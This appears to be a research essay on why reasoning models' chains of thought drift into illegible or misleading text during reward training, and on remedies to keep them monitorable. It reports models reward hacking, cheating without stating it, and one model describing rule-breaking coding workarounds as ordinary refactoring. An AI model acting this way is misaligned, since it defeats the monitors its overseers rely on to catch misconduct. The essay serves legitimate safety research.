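*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) measures a similar mismatch in a model that finds objects in pictures. The model reasons about the picture, names an object's category and draws a box around the object, but the reward depends only on the box. After 500 steps of reward training, the share of test cases with the right box and the wrong category rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. Of 10,000 cases, 229 had this mismatch only after training and 132 only before, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. But the increase is small, and a wrong category doesn't prove that the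 word has a new meaning, since the model may ignore the category when it draws the box.

The reply about changed meaning applies to a model that keeps the human mix of sound and flawed traces, but not to one that learns to write sound traces more often. Learning this may be difficult on very hard problems. If most people who get the answer right are guessing, their traces are a poor guide, and the model has to find an argument that hardly anyone would write. That argument could still be in plain English, but Sullivan and Koller's measure doesn't distinguish clear text from unclear text, so the argument can count as drift just as gibberish can.

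The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit. In the example above, each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.46 to the combined drift, so a moderate limit would still allow very high accuracy. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steep this trade-off is and that their experiments don't test the theorem. As supporting evidence, they cite DeepSeek-R1, where a reward for keeping to one language improved readability but somewhat reduced performance. Whether readable reasoning has to reduce performance is an empirical question, and a model may find an unreadable solution more easily even when a readable one exists.

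### Illegible passages in open models

Larger models do sometimes write nonsense in their chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models on difficult science questions. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model in the Qwen family, often mixed meaningless phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, but wrote their answers in coherent text. The Claude models' reasoning was noticeably more legible.

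Reward training is a likely cause of the illegible text, because DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 and R1-Zero were trained from, almost never produced it. Illegibility also increased with question difficulty. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis about new tasks, although a hard question at test time isn't the same as a new task during training.

To find out whether the strange passages were useful, Jose cut the reasoning where it became hard to read and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. The illegible text may have helped, but the cut also removed everything after it, including any readable steps. A model stopped halfway would probably do worse even if all its reasoning were clear. Cutting legible traces at the same points would show how much of the loss comes from stopping early.

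A second test suggests that the illegible text isn't better than English. Jose sampled 100 chains of thought from QwQ for each question and checked whether legibility correlated with correctness. Less legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was only about 0.06. If QwQ had developed a private language better than English, attempts that used more of it should generally have succeeded more often.

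This evidence is also limited because a model may write less legibly when it is struggling. Illegible attempts could then fail more often even if writing that way helped. So illegible text may help a model on the attempts where it appears, but these results don't suggest that models need it to do well.

### o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders rarely see the full reasoning of closed models, so most evidence comes from developers and the evaluators they work with. The clearest case of words changing meaning comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed the model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, to study how often it reasoned about how a task was scored or monitored.

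Early in training, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario that might be monitoring or grading it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these words. They note that words such as "disclaim" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning, are easier to spot. To find those, they looked for terms that were far more frequent in the reasoning than in ordinary web text. Changed meanings were just as easy to overlook in the translation game.

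The new meanings are related to the ordinary ones. "Watchers" is a natural name for whoever is checking the work, and a reader who knows the context could learn it quickly. The model also broadened the meaning of proper names, as people do when they call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five test environments, "Redwood" came up more often than "OpenAI".

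Some GPT-5 reasoning was much harder to interpret. One excerpt from METR's evaluation, which Sullivan and Koller reproduce, consists of short lines such as "Ear illusions." and phrases that trail off into stray quotation marks. An excerpt this short can't show how common such text is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that Astra, released in September 2026, reasons in a more compressed style than the earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its evaluators could generally understand the reasoning but found more phrases with unclear meanings. They expect that more context would explain some of these phrases, but not all. The evaluation covered only single exchanges, but AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra becomes less legible later in longer tasks.

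OpenAI also found that Astra's chains of thought were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. In impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to describe openly how it got round the constraint. Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. In some health questions, a change to the prompt affected Astra's answers, but in its chain of thought Astra justified them on other, seemingly independent grounds.

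These cases resemble functional drift, because the trace leads a reader to expect something different from what the model does. However, they are evidence of a difference between two models rather than a change during one training run. OpenAI considers the wording in the coding tasks more ambiguous, but not necessarily a deliberate attempt to hide anything. It is also fairly confident that no significant reward for the content of the reasoning affected Astra.

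All three kinds of drift have some counterpart in reasoning models. R1 and QwQ produce broken text, o3 used ordinary words in new ways, and Astra sometimes describes its actions misleadingly. None of the frontier models comes close to the collapse of the unprotected translation agents, whose English BLEU score fell by half.

### Four possible explanations

The most worrying possibility is that models develop a useful private code. Models can use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until people could no longer read it, with little loss of information for the models. Jose's cutting experiment is also consistent with a private code. But the near-zero correlation between illegibility and success counts against a code that works better than English. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra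 conceals reasoning inside ordinary, apparently unrelated text, which is only one kind of private code.

Odd text could also be a leftover habit. Reward training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. In one of Sullivan and Koller's problems, a Gemma model trained with RLVR wrote "Chicken sausages are 38. Chicken sausages are 38." and then solved the problem correctly. The repetition didn't lower the reward, so training didn't remove it.

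Habits like these better explain why odd text persists than why it spreads. If a useless phrase appears equally often in right and wrong attempts, the training updates for and against it cancel out on average. It can still become more common by chance because the gradient estimates are noisy. Jose discusses another route, in which a meaningless word becomes a cue for the next useful step, so removing it would hurt the model's performance.

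A more ordinary explanation is that the models are writing compressed notes. People leave out words when they write for themselves, and pretraining text includes plenty of notes, abbreviations and jargon. One GPT-5.5 trace in the system card begins "We need answer multiple choice", which is ungrammatical but clear. This explanation fits Astra's shorter reasoning and AISI's view that some of the unclear phrases would make sense in context. It doesn't explain repeated sentences or random words, which make a text longer without adding anything.

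Finally, sampling noise can derail a model. The model samples each word, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one and has to continue from it. If each word had a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the model, this would affect about 5% of 500-word traces but 39% of 5,000-word ones. This would explain why Jose found more illegible text towards the end of a trace. But noise alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 was nearly always legible, or why o3 kept using the same words in new ways. It also can't explain the gap between Sullivan and Koller's two kinds of training, because their models always chose the most probable word when writing the traces for the test.

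No single explanation covers all the observations. The compressed-notes explanation fits Astra best, while leftover habits or noise fit the broken passages in R1 and QwQ. The new uses of "watchers" and "Redwood" look more like jargon than a code. Of the four explanations, a useful private code has the weakest evidence, but existing experiments can't rule it out.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by editing only the illegible passages of a trace and letting the model continue. The table gives the change in accuracy that each explanation predicts.

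| Explanation | Delete the passage | Replace it with odd text from another problem | Rewrite it in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | Falls | Falls | Falls, if the rewriter can't read the code |
| Habit that contributes nothing | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Habit that works as a cue | Falls | Little change, if the same cue appears | May fall |
| Compressed notes | Falls | Falls | Little change |
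| Sampling noise | Little change, or rises | Little change | Little change |

Any edit produces text the model wouldn't have written, which can itself lower accuracy. Making the same edits to legible passages of similar length would show how large that effect is.

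## Applying the remedies to chain-of-thought training

Every remedy from the communication games has a counterpart in the training of reasoning models. Developers already use some of these, including supervised training on readable traces and a reward for keeping to one language. Others, such as training with many readers, are still mostly analogies. A message in the translation game only had to be good English with the right meaning. A chain of thought used for monitoring must also reflect how the model reached its answer, so a remedy that makes traces easy to read may not make them informative.

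### Supervised starts and KL penalties

DeepSeek-AI began R1-Zero's reward training directly on a pretrained model, with no supervised training on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the resulting traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of the pretraining text.

For R1, the company first trained the same base model on thousands of readable traces, a stage it calls the cold start. To make these traces, R1-Zero wrote several for each question, and a program discarded those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using these as examples, and people checked the results.

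The new style lasted. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek-AI cautions that this human tone comes from the examples it chose and may lead users to trust the model too much.

The cold start is well tested as a way to set a style, but there is less evidence that it prevents illegible text. In Jose's study of difficult science questions, the average illegibility score was 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. The cold start and R1's other changes together lowered the score only slightly.

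R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty, but a weak one, with a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model could drift, but not how far. Suppose the penalty allowed the odds of an unusual word to at most double relative to the reference. With a fixed reference, the odds could only double over the whole run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400, so with a moving reference the odds could grow by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Elastic Reset avoids this problem because every reset keeps some of the original weights.

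Another group of researchers varied the KL penalty in small models that had learned from R1's traces. They tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and negative ones, which reward a model for moving away from the reference. With negative coefficients, the models often solved the problem in clear English and then added a long tail of random or repeated characters. The tail increased the divergence without losing the reward for a correct answer. At a low sampling temperature, the models often stayed legible even with a negative coefficient.

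A trace can therefore have a high KL divergence from the reference and still contain clear reasoning. These runs don't show that a positive penalty protects legibility, because traces in this set-up were mostly normal at ordinary temperatures anyway. The translation game gave little support for KL penalties either.

The closest counterpart of supervised self-play (S2P) would be to keep training on human-written solutions throughout RLVR. None of these experiments includes that, so for now it is an analogy. In the games, S2P protected only the kinds of text in its human examples. That weakness would probably carry over to RLVR, and the hardest problems, where Sullivan and Koller expect the most drift, have the fewest human solutions.

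### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek-AI added a second protection to R1, a language-consistency reward. It is equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

reward = correctness + format + (target-language words / all words).

The company tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of target-language words stayed stable during training with the reward but gradually fell without it. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was about the same in both runs, while the coding score was slightly lower with the reward. This small difference on one of the two benchmarks is weak support for the trade-off between drift and reward that Sullivan and Koller describe.

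*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studied the same problem in more languages. The study translated GSM8K, the school math problems that Sullivan and Koller used, into five languages and trained three small models with RLVR on each translation. The table gives the share of words in the question's language after training, with the gain in accuracy in brackets. Before training, every share was between 75% and 99%.

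| Language of the questions | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

The researchers call the switch to English cross-lingual collapse. OLMo, whose pretraining text was mostly English, collapsed in every language. The other two models collapsed only in Thai or Ukrainian, for which they probably had less pretraining text. In the Ukrainian run, Llama switched to English between about steps 100 and 250, while its accuracy rose sharply.

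The model occasionally samples an English trace, and because English traces are more often correct, training makes English more probable, as it would any successful behavior. Harder problems strengthen this effect. After 2,000 steps on Korean school problems, Qwen still wrote 94% of its words in Korean, but when harder problems were added, it wrote only 14.5% in Korean. Its accuracy was also higher than without them, by 4.4 points on the school problems and almost 20 points on MATH500, a harder test, although some of that gain may come from practice on harder material.

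However, a large gain doesn't always require a switch to English. Llama kept 84% of its words in Thai and still gained 16.3 points in that language, almost as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching.

The researchers then tried several remedies on the Ukrainian run. They tried a language-consistency reward, a lower sampling temperature during training, sampling only from the most probable words that together make up 80% of the probability (top-p), and a mix of problems in four languages. The starting values below come from subtracting the published changes.

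| Llama, Ukrainian questions | School problems: accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH500: accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| RLVR, no remedy | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% | 83.2% |
| Four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% | 77.5% |

All three remedies in the table kept the traces in Ukrainian and preserved 57% to 69% of the accuracy gain on the school problems. On MATH500, the lower temperature preserved only 1.8 points of the 12-point gain, top-p preserved almost nothing, and the four-language mix ended below the starting model. The language-consistency reward also prevented the collapse, but the gain on the school problems was smaller.

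These losses show that a model reasons worse in a language it knows less well. They don't show that legible reasoning hurts performance in general, or that a model does worse in clear English than in strange English, because the collapsed traces are in ordinary English that an English speaker can follow. Sullivan and Koller doubt whether mixing languages counts as drift at all, since bilingual people do it too.

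A rough calculation suggests how strong a language reward needs to be. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the language reward has weight λ. Switching to English then raises the total reward only if the gain in accuracy is greater than λ times the drop in the share of words in the target language. Compared with the run at temperature 0.8, the collapsed Ukrainian run scored 5.3 points higher on the school problems, and its share of Ukrainian words was 80.9 points lower. The switch would therefore stop raising the total reward once λ was above 0.053/0.809, or about 0.07. R1's language reward had a weight of 1, so a much smaller weight might have been enough, although comparing two separately trained models is only a rough guide.

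The reward also remedies only language mixing, because it measures only which language the words come from. A trace of random English words gets the full reward, and so does one that uses "watchers" to mean whatever is grading the model.

### Sampling temperature and length budgets

Lower temperatures make rare behaviour rarer, so training has fewer chances to reward it. Suppose a model starts a trace in English 1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, this falls to about 0.3%, and the chance of at least one English trace in 16 attempts at a question falls from 15% to 5%. With a top-p of 0.8, that chance is zero, because the usual opening alone accounts for more than 80% of the probability. But the incentive to switch remains, so a lower temperature may only delay a collapse in a longer run.

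The group that varied the KL penalty also tested how temperature affects nonsense in the reasoning traces. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school math problems at a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for less predictable text. Accuracy held steady or rose while the traces filled with odd words. When they removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw little or no nonsense. In a longer run on about 64,000 harder problems, nonsense appeared at 1.5 even without the bonus, and it remained when they sampled from the trained model at the normal temperature of 1.

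The nonsense seemed to contribute nothing to the reasoning, which was clear before and after it, and the model had apparently learned to ignore it. Some of the same words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several separate runs. Shared habits of the starting model would explain this overlap more naturally than each run drifting in its own direction, as Sullivan and Koller believe theirs did.

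These experiments are good evidence that very high temperatures can cause nonsense in small models. The temperatures were deliberately unrealistic, so the experiments don't explain illegible traces in models trained at ordinary settings. Still, DeepSeek-AI lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the last stage of R1's training after finding that a high temperature led to incoherent text.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a limit on length would make a model compress its reasoning into a private shorthand. With a target of *n*₀ tokens (words or pieces of words), the reward was

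1 for a correct answer − 0.002 × |*n* − *n*₀|,

where *n* is the actual length. This puts a high price on thinking. With a target of 50, a correct answer that takes 550 tokens earns 1 − 0.002 × 500 = 0, so a 50-token guess with any chance of being right does better. In a run of about 30,000 problems with this target, the model mostly stopped doing useful reasoning and learned to hit 50 tokens exactly. With a more forgiving penalty and targets that shrank during training, it reached about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The researchers found no compressed reasoning that was both illegible and useful.

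A target length that is too long may be worse for legibility than one that is too short. Another researcher, training a small model to forecast events, found that its traces were shrinking and penalised those that strayed from a target length. Targets of around 600 tokens produced normal text, 1,000 produced strange text, and 1,600, the original average, produced gibberish. The logs no longer exist, so this evidence is anecdotal. A plausible explanation is that a model made to write more than the task needs will add filler, which the reward doesn't require to make sense.

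### Why Claude's traces are readable

Anthropic's Claude models write unusually clear traces, which seems to show that heavy reward training needn't damage legibility. Some researchers have disputed this online, arguing that Anthropic's training has shaped the traces all along. In some runs, graders saw the traces by accident. Rewarding clear final answers may also make the traces clearer, because the same weights produce both. And if a new model first learns from an older model's traces, it inherits their style. On this view, traces drift by default, and Claude has never been trained without something to counteract that.

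Others think a model that starts with clear traces may keep them, and that o3 is the exception that needs explaining. They note that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families also write fairly ordinary text. They also object that the sceptics' view is hard to test, because no observation could count against it if illegible traces are treated as evidence of drift and legible ones as evidence of a hidden countermeasure.

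The history of o3 complicates both accounts. According to a participant who has studied its traces, reward training changed the meanings of words, but the long runs of repeated filler came mostly from later safety training, which included supervised training on chains of thought. If that is right, training on traces can make them worse, so we can't assume that any pressure on Claude's traces made them clearer.

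Finished models can't settle the argument because most of their training is secret. A controlled test would start several runs from one model and give them the same tasks. The first run would reward only correct final answers. The second would also reward clear answers, and the third would reward correct answers and clarity throughout the trace. A fourth would begin from less tidy traces. If rewarding clear answers also made the traces clearer, spillover would be real. If all the runs that started with clear traces stayed clear, the starting traces would matter more. Until somebody publishes such a test, we know from Claude that capable models can write readable traces, but not which remedy is responsible.

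### DeepSeek-R1 as iterated learning

R1's training looks much like seeded iterated learning (SIL), in which a student imitates a teacher that has trained on the task reward. DeepSeek-AI ran this cycle twice. R1-Zero was the first teacher, and the base model trained on its rewritten traces was the first student. That student then went through reward training and became the second teacher. It produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, which the company combined with about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing and translation. The second student was again the original base model, trained on the combined examples and then put through a final stage of reward training.

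| | SIL in the translation game | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the student imitates | The teacher's most probable messages | Sampled traces with correct answers |
| Filter for readability | None | Removes mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks |
| Where the student starts | The previous student's weights | The original base model |
| Amount of imitation | 200 updates, against 4,000 for the teacher | About 800,000 examples, seen two or three times |
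| Generations | Many | Two |
| Final stage | Imitation | Reward training |

The filter is the most important difference. SIL relied on brief imitation to lose a teacher's irregular habits, but R1's second student trained far too long for that to work, so a program had to remove the bad examples. The program can remove only what it can detect. If 5% of the traces mix languages and the filter catches nine in ten of them, only about 0.5% of the remaining traces are mixed. But if 40% use an ordinary English word in a new sense, the filter catches none of them, and the student trains on that use in 240,000 of its 600,000 reasoning examples. R1's cycle could therefore reinforce changes in word meaning, although it was supposed to remove drift.

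Restarting students from the pretrained model also worked better in R1 than in SIL. When Lu and colleagues tried it, the task score soon stopped rising. R1's students did not have this problem, probably because 600,000 worked examples pass on far more of the teacher's skill than 200 updates did. Restarting discards any weight changes not reflected in the examples, so R1 is closer than SIL to the theory of iterated learning, in which every learner has the same prior.

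Indirect evidence suggests that the imitation step improves legibility. DeepSeek-AI also trained smaller models on the 800,000 examples, with no reward training afterwards. In Jose's study, their illegibility scores were about 3.3, compared with 4.30 for R1, which had learned from the same examples but then trained on rewards for another 1,700 steps. This fits the results from SIL, where the English score began to fall as soon as imitation stopped. However, the smaller models were built on different base models, so the last stage of reward training may not account for the gap. Testing R1 just before and just after that stage would be a better comparison.

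Generating the examples took 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek-AI reports for R1-Zero and R1 together, or about 3%, not counting the annotators' work. Training on them can also reduce the variety of the model's language, which is harder to notice. Guo and colleagues found that repeated self-training removes rare constructions first, and filtering for tidy traces could speed this up. Two generations are probably too few to do much damage, but a developer who trains each new model on the last one's traces goes through more.

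### Readers and checkable steps

In chain-of-thought training, the natural counterpart to training with many partners is rewarding text that another model can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this on school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. The prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution from it in the "helpful" role, or a wrong one in the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

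The sneaky prover writes wrong solutions meant to deceive the verifier, which forces the verifier to look for actual errors. If the verifier saw only honest attempts, it could learn to trust any solution with a confident tone and neat steps, and the helpful prover would learn to write that way. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But they got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same method also produces errors that are harder for people to spot.

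This is direct evidence that a reward based on one reader can help other readers, including people. However, the helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues also studied solutions written for a reader, not the long private chain of thought that comes before an answer.

A simpler reward would use the test from Sullivan and Koller's experiment, in which an outside model sees part of a trace and guesses the answer. The reward would be the probability that this reader assigns to the right answer. A model could exploit this by writing "the answer is 16" in its first sentence, which would earn a high reward without explaining anything. Scoring the reader on intermediate results instead of the final answer would help, but somebody has to decide which results matter. By analogy with the games, where a varied population makes a private code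 harder to establish, using several readers from different model families would do the same here. Keeping one reader out of training for the final test is also an analogy.

The four-language experiment on cross-lingual collapse is the closest thing to multitask training. Like the earlier results from the strategy game, it shows that adding tasks protects a language only if those tasks counteract the particular drift. Adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian ones didn't help at all, probably because switching to English worked well for both.

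The counterpart of grounding is to have a program check steps of the trace, such as calculations, code or formal proofs. Checking the arithmetic prevents false equations, but it doesn't keep the words around them from changing meaning. In the trace about Lily's friends, a calculator would accept "50 + 50 = 100" because the sum is correct. To catch the error, the checker would also need Lily's correct total.

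Another limit is that few tasks outside mathematics and programming have steps that a program can verify. Even within those fields, DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of R1's mathematics training because their correctness is hard to determine, and it checked programs by running the finished code against test cases.

### Whether graders should see the trace

Any reward for the trace encourages the model to write what the grader scores highly. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for stating its intention to cheat could learn to cheat without stating it. A remedy for illegible text could likewise make the trace look better while removing the evidence of misbehaviour that a monitor needs. This risk is more serious than the one in the games, where a receiver could at worst misread a message.

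Grading models can also be wrong. DeepSeek-AI avoided them for reasoning tasks because a model can learn to score well without doing what the developers want, which is called reward hacking. When it trained with a helpfulness grader, the score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It used such scores only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage. The helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but the safety grader scored the whole trace.

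The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advise, as good practice, against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had earlier graded reasoning traces by accident, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis, including its assessment of the evidence that monitorability wasn't damaged. But one accident without obvious damage is weak support for grading traces on purpose.

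Hiding the trace from graders doesn't keep it legible, because the reward still permits illegible traces. It also doesn't guarantee that the model reasons in the trace. In The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), AI safety researchers say that GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. The practical question is therefore which remedies act on the form of a trace without evaluating its content.

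| Remedy | Evidence in reasoning models | Judges content during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable traces before RLVR | Used in R1; effect on style clear, on legibility uncertain | No, but the choice of examples does |
| KL penalty with a fixed reference | Little evidence that it protects legibility | No |
| Lower sampling temperature | Tested in small models | No |
| Language-consistency reward | Tested, with a small to moderate cost | No, it only counts words |
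| Filter and retrain from the base model | Used in R1; evidence for legibility is indirect | Depends on the filter |
| Reward from another reader | Tested on written solutions to school problems | Yes |
| Reward for checkable steps | Mostly an analogy for legibility | Yes, for whatever the program checks |

The filter needs care because selecting traces for a model to imitate also rewards them. Suppose that 20% of traces openly describe a shortcut that breaks the rules, and a filter for "good" traces removes 90% of these and no others. They then make up only 2.4% of the remaining examples (0.02 out of 0.82). The student learns to mention the shortcut less often, whether or not it learns to use the shortcut less. Filtering for repetition or mixed languages mostly avoids this problem, but using a language model to judge whether the reasoning looks sound does not.

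A compromise is to let the model reason in any form and reward clarity only in the explanation it writes for a reader afterward, which a grader or verifier would score. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests something similar, with summaries in the user's language. The explanation would be readable, but it may not match the reasoning, and if spillover is real, the reward will affect the trace anyway.

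### Decisions for a training run

No experiment has compared all these remedies in one large model, so the order below is based as much on the resources each remedy requires and its risks as on evidence. Remedies that leave the content of traces alone come first.

1. **Save the starting point.** Before RLVR, keep a frozen copy of the model and a few hundred of its traces on easy and hard problems. Choose at least two outside models as readers and never use them in training.
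2. **Control what graders see.** Log the exact input to every grader and search it automatically for reasoning text. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a written rule isn't enough.
3. **Start with mild settings.** Begin from readable supervised traces, sample at a temperature of about 1 or a little lower, and avoid bonuses for unpredictable text and exact targets for length.
4. **Log form at every checkpoint.** Besides accuracy, length, repetition and NLL under the frozen copy, as in the games, record the share of words in each language. List the words whose frequency has risen most, and read them in context. Report hard problems and the last part of long traces separately, because that is where Jose found the most illegible text.
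5. **Log usefulness to a monitor.** Measure how well the outside readers predict the model's answers and actions from its traces. OpenAI has released data and code for evaluating monitorability, and in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) the company says it runs such evaluations during training as well as before deployment. Use the results to decide whether to change or stop a run, not as a reward.
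6. **Change one thing at a time.** When a warning sign appears, return to the last good checkpoint and run two branches, one with the remedy and one without. The difference in accuracy between them is the cost of the remedy.

The right change depends on which measure has moved.

| Sign | What to try first | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The share of words in the intended language falls | A slightly lower temperature or top-p | A language-consistency reward with a small weight |
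| Nonsense or repetition increases | Remove length targets and bonuses for unpredictable text; lower the temperature | Filter for form and retrain from the base model |
| Familiar words take on new uses | Write a glossary and test whether monitors can follow the traces with it | Replace the new uses in the training examples, then retrain from the base model |
| Traces become very short or empty | Remove any reward for brevity | Test whether the model solves the tasks equally well with no trace, and rely more on monitoring its actions |
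| Traces read well, but outside readers predict actions less accurately | Check whether a grader or filter has been judging content | Pause the run and return to a checkpoint from before the decline |

The last sign matters most because it can appear while every measure of form looks normal. More pressure for readable text would be the wrong response, since it could widen the gap between what the trace describes and what the model does.
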